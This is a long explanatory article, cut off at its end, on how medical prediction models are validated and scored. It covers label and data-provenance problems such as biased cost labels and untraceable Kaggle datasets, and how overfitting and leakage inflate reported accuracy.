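# Machine learning for finding patterns in medical data, and how reliable its findings are

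## What it means to find a pattern in health data, and how accuracy is measured

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one a programmer wrote. In medicine, the examples are patients. Each has data (a scan, a heart tracing, blood results, years of clinic visits) and often an answer, such as whether a biopsy found cancer. An algorithm searches for patterns that link the data to the answer, and a doctor can then apply the resulting rule to new patients. The methods range from logistic regression, an old statistical technique that adds up weighted risk factors, to deep neural networks, which can have millions of adjustable numbers and take in raw images.

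A prediction model is a rule that turns a patient's data into a risk or a diagnosis. *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (Arshi, Wynants and colleagues, 2025) estimates that journals had published nearly 250,000 articles presenting new models by 2024. A pattern can hold in one hospital's records but not in another's, or hold everywhere without helping any patients, so researchers need ways to measure how good a model is and an order in which to run the tests.

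### Three tasks

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides data analysis into description, prediction and causal inference. The same records and even the same algorithms can be used for all three, but each requires different evidence to support a finding.

Prediction maps inputs to an answer that somebody has recorded, known as the label. Google's algorithm for diabetic eye disease, for example, learned to map images to diagnoses from more than 120,000 images classified by 54 ophthalmologists. Formally, the aim is to choose the function $f$ that minimizes the average error $E[\ell(Y, f(X))]$, where $X$ is the patient's data, $Y$ the label and $\ell$ a penalty for being wrong. Because the labels exist, anyone can check the predictions against them. A predictive pattern counts as a discovery once it holds in patients whose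 data were not used in the fitting, and it becomes useful only if using it leads to better decisions.

Clustering is a form of description that groups similar patients without using labels. A researcher may then propose that the groups are subtypes of a disease. The result can't be scored against a recorded answer, and many clustering methods return the number of groups requested whether or not the patients fall into natural ones. A proposed subtype therefore needs to reappear in other patients, and its members need to differ from those in the other groups in something the algorithm did not use to form them, such as survival or response to a drug.

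The third task is to search for associations that suggest a cause or a treatment. The goal is to estimate a quantity like the average treatment effect, which *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) writes as $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$. This is the average difference between patients' outcomes with the treatment and the same patients' outcomes without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes in one person, so predictive accuracy cannot establish the effect. Hernán and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death in heart failure. A previous hospital stay may be an excellent predictor, but that does not mean refusing to admit patients would save lives.

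Estimating the effect of smoking in pregnancy on infant death requires adjusting for other ways in which women who smoke differ from those who don't, such as diet, drinking and prenatal care. An algorithm that picks adjustment variables by strength of association will also pick birthweight, which smoking lowers. Adjusting for birthweight produces the "birthweight paradox", in which smoking appears to protect small babies. Only knowledge from outside the dataset shows that birthweight should be left out. Randomly assigning the treatment removes most of this dependence on outside knowledge. Where a trial is impossible, a causal claim rests on assumptions that the data cannot fully check, so an association found in health records is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

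### Building and testing a prediction model

Developers first assemble the data by choosing the patients, the label, and measurements taken before the outcome. They then usually split the patients into groups. They fit the model on the largest group, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. They tune the model by trying different settings, such as how complicated it may become, and keeping whichever works best on patients outside the fitting group. Finally, they test the chosen model on patients who weren't used for fitting or tuning.

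The last step matters because a model nearly always looks too accurate when it is scored on the patients it was trained on. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, measured this in data on 20,207 people from CRASH-2, a trial in trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They built models from four real predictors and ten columns of random noise, using samples of 200 to 10,000 patients. With all the data, the model's AUROC was 0.815 (this measure is explained below; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In small samples, the AUROC on the training patients ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. The cause is overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its sample, here including patterns in the noise columns. Leakage, in which information unavailable in real use reaches the model during development, can inflate even the score on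 the untouched patients.

Splitting the data at random is the most familiar safeguard, and Collins and colleagues advise against it in most cases. A small dataset becomes two smaller ones, one too small to build a stable model and the other too small to test it; in the CRASH-2 samples the test scores scattered widely and fell below the true value. A random split also tempts researchers to split again until the result pleases them. They prefer two methods that use every patient:

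- In cross-validation, the developers divide the patients into, say, ten groups, build the model on nine and test it on the tenth, rotate until each group has served as the test, and average the results.
- In bootstrapping, they draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and rebuild the whole model on it. The gap between its score there and its score on the original patients estimates the optimism. They repeat this some 500 times and subtract the average gap from the model's first score.

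Rebuilding a deep neural network hundreds of times often takes too much computation, so a single split of the data into training and test sets may be unavoidable. Both sets then need to be very large.

All of this is internal validation, which means testing on patients from the same source as those used for development. (Machine learning papers often call the data used for tuning the "validation set", which is a different thing.) External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place or period. An intermediate design holds out one hospital or region at a time. The ISARIC 4C model, which estimates the risk that an adult with acute covid-19 will deteriorate, was tested this way using data from 74,944 patients in nine regions of the UK, and its AUROCs were all between 0.75 and 0.77.

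In practice, researchers use validation terms loosely. In their 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues complain that many studies test models on held-out patients from the training population, or on very similar patients. They say only independently collected data would show how well a model works elsewhere. Collins and colleagues object to the word "validated" altogether, because it suggests that the model passed a test when it strictly means only that someone ran one. A good result in one population does not guarantee a good result in another.

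### Measures of accuracy

A prediction model usually gives each patient a probability. Before anyone can act on it, someone has to choose a cut-off above which the model flags the patient. Comparing the flags with who is actually ill gives four counts: true positives (TP, flagged and ill), false positives (FP, flagged but well), false negatives (FN, not flagged but ill) and true negatives (TN, not flagged and well). Three standard measures are calculated from these counts.

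- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of people with the condition whom the model flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of people without it whom the model leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged people who have the condition.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Of the 894 women in the data, 434 had cancer. At a cut-off of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the women with cancer and missed 20, and it also flagged 164 women without cancer. Its sensitivity was therefore 95%, its specificity 64% and its PPV 72%. A doctor with a flagged patient needs the PPV, because sensitivity and specificity both start from the true diagnosis, which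 the doctor does not have.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a cut-off. It is the share of all possible pairs of one person with the condition and one without in which the person with the condition has the higher score. It also equals the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every cut-off, which is where the name comes from. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, so it ordered about 91% of nearly 200,000 pairs correctly. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though no woman would then seem to need major surgery.

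A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the condition occurs, so that among people given a risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 have it. The crudest check compares the number of cases observed with the number expected, which is the sum of all the predicted probabilities. In one group of women, there were 23% more cancers than the ADNEX model predicted. A calibration plot gives more detail because it plots observed frequency against predicted risk across the whole range, and a model can overestimate risk for some patients while underestimating it for others. Developers can often correct poor calibration by refitting the probabilities to local data. This doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so the AUROC stays the same.

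Net benefit brings in what happens after the flag. Let $p$ be the risk at which a doctor and patient would just be willing to act. At that point the expected gain from treating a person who may be ill equals the expected harm from treating one who may be well, so the harm of a false alarm is $p/(1-p)$ times the benefit of a true one. With $n$ people in all,

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

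Acting at a risk of 10% gives a weight of 1/9, which means accepting up to nine needless operations for each cancer treated. Net benefit is measured in true positives per person. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains that a net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as finding 7 cases per 100 people with no false alarms. Analysts compare the model's net benefit with that of acting on nobody, which is zero, and that of acting on everybody. A decision curve plots this comparison over a range of reasonable values of $p$.

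At a 10% threshold, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman the more extensive operation. On the counts above, this small difference is equivalent to sparing about 13 in every 100 women an unnecessary major operation without missing any more cancers.

### A screening example

Suppose a health service uses the model to test 100,000 people, of whom 0.5% have the disease, and that sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The model flags 450 of the 500 people who are ill and wrongly flags 9,950 of the 99,500 who are well. Only 450 of the 10,400 flagged people are ill, so the PPV is about 4%.

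| | ADNEX, women awaiting surgery | Screening example |
|---|---|---|
| People | 894 | 100,000 |
| Share with the disease | 49% | 0.5% |
| True positives | 414 | 450 |
| False positives | 164 | 9,950 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 90% |
| Specificity | 64% | 90% |
| PPV | 72% | 4% |
| Net benefit at p = 10% | 0.44 | −0.007 |
| Net benefit of acting on everyone | 0.43 | −0.11 |

The screening model has much higher specificity, but its PPV is much lower because healthy people outnumber ill ones by 199 to 1. At $p$ = 10%, its net benefit is 0.0045 − 0.0995 × 1/9, or about −0.007, which is better than treating everyone but worse than treating no one. Net benefit is positive only when the PPV exceeds $p$, so these flags would be useful if the next step were a cheap repeat blood test that people would accept at a 4% risk of being ill, but harmful if it were an operation.

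None of this would show in the AUROC. A model with this sensitivity and specificity can easily have an AUROC above 0.9, and the value is about 0.96 if the scores of ill and well people follow bell curves of equal width. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen well person, so the 199-to-1 imbalance between the groups does not affect it.

The cut-off is also part of the problem. Researchers often choose the point that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, which, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence, here a risk of 0.5%. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a well-calibrated version of the model with a cut-off at 10% risk would find only about 265 of the 500 cases, but with about 640 false alarms instead of 9,950. The PPV would rise to about 29% and the net benefit would become positive,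 while the AUROC would stay the same.

### Which measures to report

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures against two conditions in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the final version of their guidance. The first is that the measure is "proper", meaning that no wrong model can be expected to score better than the true probabilities. The second is that it either keeps statistical quality separate from clinical value or weighs the consequences of errors correctly. Seventeen measures meet both conditions, fourteen meet one, and the F1 score, which is popular in machine learning and combines PPV with sensitivity, meets neither. Accuracy, the share of people classified correctly, also does poorly. In the screening example, the model is 90% accurate, but declaring all 100,000 people healthy would be 99.5% accurate. When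 the team recalibrated ADNEX, its probabilities moved closer to the truth, but its accuracy and F1 score got worse.

They recommend reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks in people with and without the condition.

Researchers disagree about the AUROC. Cabitza and colleagues call it misleading because it averages over cut-offs that no doctor would use, though they would accept a version restricted to the relevant part of the curve. Van Calster and colleagues respond to this kind of argument that the AUROC properly measures ranking, that no AUROC value proves a model useful, and that restricted versions confuse ranking with usefulness. The second position seems stronger because net benefit already handles the relevant cut-offs and makes the trade-off explicit. Both groups want calibration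 and utility reported, but many published studies don't report calibration. In a random sample of 109 articles presenting regression models, Arshi and colleagues found that 80% reported a measure of discrimination, such as the AUROC, and 28% reported calibration.

### The ladder of evidence

The tests behind these measures vary widely in strength. An internal test checks whether the pattern is more than an accident of the training sample, while an external test checks whether it also holds in data from elsewhere. Both usually use old records that somebody has already cleaned, with every result filled in.

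In a silent trial, or shadow evaluation, a model runs live on current patients while clinicians cannot see its output, so it cannot affect care. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants whose AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, when it was run on live patients. The team traced the failure to dataset shift, specifically a different spread of ages, a change in which side the obstructed kidneys were on, and a new image format. After corrections, the AUROC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

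The highest level of evidence is a trial that compares outcomes between patients whose clinicians use the model and patients whose clinicians do not, preferably with random assignment. Good predictions do not guarantee better outcomes, because doctors may ignore the flags, tire of them, or have no effective treatment to offer. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a worse possibility, the harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose a model predicts that a certain kind of patient will do badly on a treatment, and doctors therefore withhold it. If those patients then do badly for lack of treatment, the prediction looks correct, and the model can keep good discrimination and calibration even though using it harms patients.

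Few clinical prediction models are externally validated or assessed for their effect on care after publication. In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) tracked later research on the models from the same 109 articles. Other publications externally validated models from 18 of the articles and assessed the effect on care for one. Researchers answered a survey about 34 of the articles, and for half of these they said that clinics had used the model. Of those 17 models, four had a later external validation and none had a published study of its effect on care. Researchers whose models were used may have been more likely to reply, so the true rate of use may be lower.

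## Where the data and the labels come from

All of these tests compare a model's predictions with recorded data, so they are only as reliable as the records. A model can rank patients well and pass external validation but still mislead doctors if its label measures something other than the disease, or if the patients in the dataset never existed.

Hospitals and insurers collect most health data to treat patients and get paid. The contents of a record depend on how ill the patient was, but also on whether they could get an appointment, what the doctor suspected and how the clinic bills.

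### Records of care

A doctor who orders a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle, usually already suspects a heart attack. The fact that the test was ordered is therefore evidence of the doctor's suspicion, even when the result is normal. A model can use this to make accurate predictions as long as doctors keep ordering the test for the same reasons. If a hospital starts testing everyone who arrives in its emergency department, the pattern disappears, even though nothing about heart disease has changed.

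Gaps in the data have causes too. In the Code & Cure podcast episode *If You Cannot Trace The Data, Do Not Trust The Model*, an emergency physician gives the example of a clinic in a low-income neighbourhood that has no scale, so its patients' weights are missing. Developers who delete incomplete records would remove mostly poor patients. Filling the gaps with the average weight would keep these patients but give them a weight that nobody measured. Developers can instead add a column that marks which values are missing. This often improves predictions, but makes the model depend more on local habits of measurement.

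Diagnosis codes exist largely for billing. A doctor may enter the code for a suspected disease to justify a test, and a hospital that earns more for complicated patients has a reason to list more diagnoses. Two hospitals with identical patients can therefore record different rates of the same disease. Some labels depend directly on what clinicians do. For example, under some definitions of sepsis, a patient counts as having it only if a clinician ordered antibiotics.

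Research studies also define outcomes differently. IJPDS's *Can a blood test predict stroke?* describes a comparison of two large national datasets. In the Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging, C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, had no clear association with strokes or "mini-strokes" about six years later. Other researchers had found a strong link in the UK Biobank. The two studies recruited people of different ages and identified strokes in different ways, so the disagreement may have little to do with biology.

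A label can also describe the wrong point in time. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviews 169 studies of AI for kidney disease. Sixty used the same public dataset of 400 cases or a copy of it, and another ten used other public benchmarks. In all 70, researchers built models to recognise disease that patients already had, not to predict who would develop it later. Recognising existing disease is much easier, and a blood test may already do it.

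### A risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to choose these patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product. The software used past insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital and compared them with measures of the patients' health, including blood pressure, blood sugar and the number of active chronic conditions.

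The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its calibration against cost, the label it was trained on, would have revealed little wrong. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. People who struggle to reach a doctor, or who receive less treatment when they do, cost less without being any healthier.

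To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained new models on the same kind of data but with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer worked with the researchers to repeat the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. In those data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new score that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

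These corrections show that the choice of label caused much of the disparity, but not that changing it improved patients' health. The new label, a count of chronic conditions, probably still understates illness among people with poor access to care, because a condition enters the record only after someone sees a doctor.

### Experts, written reports and the limit on measured accuracy

Cabitza and colleagues write that perhaps the most fundamental flaw in medical machine learning is the assumption that correct, objective labels exist. For many conditions, the label is one doctor's opinion of an image, and another doctor might disagree. Developers usually respond by collecting several opinions and taking the majority. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But doctors with similar training tend to find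 the same cases hard, and voting cannot remove mistakes they share.

Paying experts to grade 100,000 scans is expensive, so developers often use a program to extract labels from the reports that radiologists wrote at the time. Such a program can misread "no sign of pneumonia" as pneumonia. The reports also have gaps, because a radiologist may leave out something the patient's doctor already knows. Language models now do some of this extraction. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a review of nine studies on breast cancer pathology reports, found that all nine teams fully described their patients and variables but only four made their code available. Outsiders would struggle to check how the other five produced their data.

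Errors in the test labels limit how accurate even a perfect model can appear. Let $a$ be the share of people labelled ill who really are ill, and $b$ the share of people labelled well who are in fact ill. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's scores among people with the same true condition, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a - b)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

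Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the labels correctly mark 80 of them as ill but also mark 45 healthy people as ill. Then $a$ is 80/125, or 0.64, and $b$ is 20/875, or about 0.02. A perfect model would have a measured AUROC of only 0.81, and a model with a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear to have 0.75. The perfect model's measured sensitivity would be 64%, because the 45 mislabelled healthy people would count as missed cases. Its measured PPV would be 80%, because 20 correct diagnoses would count as false alarms.

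Systematic errors in the labels can make a model look more accurate than it is. If graders consistently overlook faint tumours, a model that learns to overlook them too will agree with the labels. More data labelled the same way won't reveal these errors. Developers need better labels for at least the test patients, such as biopsy results or careful regrading by a panel.

### Datasets that nobody could trace

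To look for any of these problems, a researcher has to know the data's provenance, meaning who collected the data, from whom and how. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) investigated two popular datasets for predicting stroke and diabetes on Kaggle, a website where people practise machine learning and anyone can upload data.

They took nine questions from the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model. The questions include where and when the data were collected, how the outcome was defined and how missing values were handled. Both datasets scored zero out of nine, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson is a doctoral student. The data also looked strange. The details below come from a Russian account of the study by Хусаинов (2026), *В популярных медицинских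 наборах данных нашли признаки ненадёжности*.

| | Stroke dataset | Diabetes dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 5,110 | 100,000 |
| Variables | 12 | 9 |
| Source given by the uploader | Private | Several healthcare providers, not named |
| Missing definition | Whether a clot or a bleed caused the stroke | Whether the diabetes was type 1 or type 2 |
| Oddities | Only 0.3% of values missing; ages stop at 82; glucose values change abruptly after certain patient ID numbers | 6,939 exact duplicate rows; nearly 30,000 people with a body mass index between 27 and 28 |
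| Articles using only this dataset | 103 | 20 |

Some of these oddities could have innocent explanations. Data owners sometimes cap ages to protect privacy, and two different people can match on nine variables by coincidence. The cluster of body mass indexes might mean that someone filled in missing values with an average. The lack of a strong association between blood glucose and haemoglobin A1c in the diabetes table is harder to explain, because haemoglobin A1c reflects average glucose over about three months, and in real patients the two rise and fall together. Gibson and colleagues suspect that someone simulated or altered the data, but they cannot prove it. They still argue against using the datasets, because nobody can show that the patients were real.

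A search for publications that mentioned the datasets produced 653 results. After excluding theses, preprints and other unsuitable material, the team had 125 peer-reviewed articles with prediction models, by researchers in 32 countries. One article used both datasets, and a journal had already retracted another. The stroke dataset's uploader had warned people to use it only for education. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes how some researchers nevertheless gave their own accounts of where the data came from. Two articles named clinics in Bangladesh, while others credited clinical volunteers or McKinsey health records.

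Many of the researchers wanted doctors to use their models. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. Gibson and colleagues found evidence that clinics had used three of the models, and a medical device patent cited one. Developers had turned another 11 into computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke calculators, were still online when the study came out.

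There is little evidence of clinical use. Retraction Watch mentions one article whose authors planned to use their model at an Indonesian hospital, one whose authors said theirs had diagnosed a stroke, and one whose authors were introducing theirs at a heart clinic. These cases don't show how many patients the models affected or whether any were harmed. The effect on the literature is clearer, since 86 review articles cited the models. Readers of a review see a pooled result and rarely check where each study got its patients.

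### Unverified photographs and invented labels

Image datasets have had the same problem. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) describes a Kaggle collection of children's photographs for training a model to detect autism. The collection's developer had taken the photographs from websites related to autism without verifying them. The labels therefore depended on where a picture had appeared online, and no clinician had confirmed which children were autistic. The families had not consented to this use either. A reviewer noticed the problem only when a paper was about to be published, and by December 2025 more than 90 papers had used the photographs. Springer Nature retracted or removed nearly 40 publications, and in January 2026 *JMIR Formative Research* attached an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, to one of its articles.

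Another Kaggle collection supposedly shows the drooping faces of 1,024 different stroke patients. Gibson and his supervisor Adrian Barnett found repeated pictures of Sylvester Stallone, George Clooney and Angelina Jolie in it, along with many people who had Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis with a different cause. *Scientific Reports* had published a paper on a stroke detector trained on these images, and added a warning to the paper after Retraction Watch asked about it.

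Sometimes the label appears to have no source. More than a dozen papers since 2023 have presented models for predicting blood type from fingerprints. According to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026), the images seem to come from a single collection that contains no blood types. If so, someone made up the labels, and the high accuracy in these papers is not evidence that fingerprints can predict blood type.

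### How journals and Kaggle responded

By July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the stroke or diabetes data. *Scientific Reports* retracted one by Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues (*Retraction Note*, 2026) because the researchers could give no further information about the data's origin or accuracy. They all disagreed with the decision, and one had earlier defended the dataset by citing 25 other articles that used it, which shows how researchers can accept repeated use in place of checking. Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi also objected to the retraction of their article on another stroke model (*Retraction Note*, 2026).

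Kaggle says that synthetic data are legitimate for testing methods and that it relies on uploaders to describe what they post. Gibson and colleagues want the two datasets taken down, and want journals and repositories to require people to report where their data came from. Ben Van Calster, who helped develop the reporting guidelines, thinks repositories should improve their documentation but can't control what everyone does with the data. More than 100 research teams ignored the stroke dataset's warning, which supports his second point. Journals are better placed to stop such misuse, since an editor can refuse any article whose authors can't say where their patients came from.

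Such a rule would affect a lot of research. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that Kaggle datasets were the most common source, at about 30% across 213 studies, and that 16 of the research teams did not report which dataset they used. Many of these collections may contain real scans, but each needs to be checked individually. Free data also make papers quick to produce, as with the mass-produced articles based on public health surveys.

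Some researchers now disclose the problem themselves. In *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, the researchers say they can't confirm whether their 1,000 records came from real patients, and they use the data only to benchmark methods. Others still describe the Kaggle stroke table as "a retrospective cohort", as in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*. That paper uses the table only to illustrate a statistical method, so the risk to patients is small, but the description implies a clinical origin that nobody has established.

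## How overfitting and leakage produce false accuracy

Correctly labelled data from real patients can still produce a false finding. When a dataset has far more measurements than patients, as with gene activity or brain scans, some measurements will match the label by chance. If researchers use the test patients' data to choose the model's measurements, these chance matches inflate its test accuracy.

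### A pattern found in random numbers

Suppose a study has 50 patients, 25 ill and 25 well, and uses 5,000 random numbers for each patient in place of measurements. These numbers can't predict illness, so a fair test should give an accuracy of about 50%.

Some of the random columns will still correlate with the label. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the squared correlation $r^2$ between one column and the label has a known distribution, given in *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017):

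$$r^2 \sim \text{Beta}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{n-2}{2}\right)$$

With 50 patients, a column of data unrelated to the outcome has about a 2% chance of showing a correlation with it stronger than 0.33 in either direction. Among 5,000 such columns, about 100 will exceed that level by chance, and the strongest will typically reach about 0.5. Combinations of columns can correlate even more strongly. In simulations in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013), the best combination of four variables could correlate very strongly with a variable unrelated to any of them.

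Now suppose the researchers keep the 100 strongest columns and use ten-fold cross-validation to test a model built on them. The result depends on when they choose the columns.

| Step | Choosing before the split | Choosing after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rank the columns using all 50 patients and keep the best 100 | Set aside 5 patients |
| 2 | Set aside 5 patients | Rank the columns using the other 45 and keep the best 100 |
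| 3 | Fit the model on the other 45 | Fit the model on the same 45 |
| 4 | Test it on the 5 | Test it on the 5 |
| 5 | Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next 5 patients, with the same 100 columns | Repeat steps 1 to 4 for the next 5 patients, choosing 100 columns afresh |
| Measured accuracy | Close to 100% | About 50% |

A very simple model is enough to produce the false result. Let it add up the 100 chosen columns, after reversing the sign of those that run lower in ill patients. The chosen columns have an average correlation of about 0.37 with the label, so each one moves a patient's total by an average of 0.37 standard deviations towards the correct answer. This is true of the five held-out patients as well, because they helped to choose the columns. Over 100 columns the movements add up to about 37, while the random scatter in the total is only about 9, so almost every held-out patient ends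 up on the correct side. If the held-out patients play no part in the choice, the average movement is zero and the model is guessing. (With so few patients, one run of the correct procedure could still give 40% or 60%.)

*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) discusses a model whose fitted values, based on 25 gene-activity readings, had a correlation of 0.92 with the observed values. That is impressive only if the best 25 columns from an equally large table of random numbers would usually give a lower correlation. Researchers can run a similar check on any model by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole analysis, since any accuracy above chance must then come from the procedure.

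Developers must also tune a model's settings without using data from the test patients. The usual solution is nested cross-validation, which Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*. Developers make every choice in an inner round of cross-validation and test the result in an outer round, on patients whose data did not influence those choices.

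In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) measured how much leakage inflates accuracy. They generated 50 columns of noise for samples of 20 to 1,000 imaginary people and repeated each test 50 times. When they chose columns and settings using everyone's data, cross-validation gave accuracies well above 50% in small samples, and still above 50% with 1,000 people. Nested cross-validation and a separate test set both gave about 50%, the accuracy expected by chance, at every sample size. Choosing columns using everyone's data caused most of the error and tuning the settings caused much less, although the balance could differ for models that rely less on selecting columns.

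Sasse and colleagues describe a published study in which researchers made this mistake. The study reported 91% accuracy in identifying suicidal young people from brain scans, but the journal retracted it because of how the researchers had selected the features.

### Types of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects 22 reviews of errors in machine learning research across 17 fields. All 22 reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. The paper sorts the errors into eight types. The examples below of blood pressure drugs, tissue images and autism come from this survey.

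| Type of leakage | Medical example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Scoring a model on the patients who trained it |
| Preprocessing before the split | Adding copies of rare preterm births to balance the data, so that copies of one birth land in both the training and test sets |
| Choosing predictors on all patients | The retracted brain-scan study of suicidal young people |
| Duplicate records | Splitting the Kaggle diabetes table at random, despite its repeated rows |
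| Predictors that would not be available | Using blood pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
| Training on later data than the test data | Training on patients treated in 2023 and testing on patients treated in 2018 |
| Related records on both sides | Training and testing on tissue images from the same patients |
| Unrepresentative test patients | Leaving borderline cases out of the test of an autism model |

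Some preprocessing steps do more harm than others when done before the split. Filling in a missing weight with the average of all patients leaks very little information about the test set, because one patient barely changes an average. Steps that use the label can leak much more, as in the example with random columns.

The tissue images came from a study that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients. If a model was trained on other images from the same person, it may match the tissue to that person and reproduce the answer from training. Researchers make a similar mistake when they put some slices of one brain scan in the training set and others in the test set. The same problem can arise with relatives. The Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study, includes twins, whose brains have similar patterns of connections. Sasse and colleagues found that models scored higher when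 twins could be split between the training and test sets. Keeping all the data from each patient, or each family, in the same set prevents this.

Predictors recorded after the outcome are harder to catch because splitting the data correctly into training and test sets does not remove them. Doctors prescribe blood pressure drugs after diagnosing high blood pressure, so a model that uses the prescription to predict high blood pressure is only recovering a diagnosis already made. Finding such variables requires someone who knows when and why each entry is added to the record.

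The last type, a test set without borderline cases, stretches the usual meaning of leakage, because the test is too easy but gives the model no forbidden information. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also inflates accuracy. Their total of 294 is a minimum, since most of the reviews relied on what papers reported and did not examine the code. It also can't be used to estimate how common leakage is, because the reviews were not a representative sample of research. To help researchers find these errors, they propose a form with 21 questions, in which researchers give a specific argument that each type of leakage is absent.

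### Why larger studies often report lower accuracy

In *Machine learning for medical imaging* (2022), Varoquaux and Cheplygina combined 478 studies that used machine learning to diagnose Alzheimer's disease or its early stages. Studies with more patients tended to report lower accuracy, even though more patients should make a model better. The problem was clearest for the most useful task, predicting which people with mild memory problems will get worse.

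Reported accuracy also falls as sample size grows in studies of other conditions. Vabalas and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between reported accuracy and the logarithm of sample size in 55 studies of autism, half of which had 80 participants or fewer. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* notes that small psychiatric imaging studies have reported accuracies as high as 95%, while large studies of the same diagnostic question get about 60–65%. *Brain disease research based on functional magnetic resonance imaging data* describes a similar decline for schizophrenia.

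Chance combined with selective reporting is part of the explanation. If a model's true accuracy is 75%, a test on 40 patients will usually give a figure between 61% and 88%, while a test on 1,000 will usually give one between 72% and 78%. If ten teams each test such a model on 40 patients, the luckiest will probably report about 85%, and journals are more likely to publish that result than a disappointing one. One team can produce the same effect by trying ten methods and reporting only the best result.

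Leakage adds to this, because it inflates accuracy most in small samples. Small studies also often recruit clear-cut cases at one hospital and scan them all on the same machine, whereas large studies use several scanners and include more doubtful diagnoses. The lower accuracy of the large studies is therefore probably closer to what a clinic would see. There has been some real progress, since later Alzheimer's studies did better than earlier ones of similar size, even among the large ones.

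The role of luck is easier to see in competitions. Kaggle competitors see their scores on one test set while they work, but the final ranking uses another that stays hidden until the end. Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined eight medical imaging competitions. In five, a model's score typically changed more between the two test sets than the gap between the winner and a model at the edge of the top 10%. In a sixth, on finding collapsed lungs, scores fell on the hidden set by more than that gap, which suggests that competitors had overfitted to the scores they could see. Only two winners led by more than the noise. Most published studies have no hidden test set, so nobody can tell how much of a reported improvement comes from repeated attempts on the same patients.

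### Predictions that change when a model is refitted

Even an accuracy estimate that isn't inflated by overfitting or leakage is an average over many patients. Two models can have the same average accuracy and predict very different risks for the same patient.

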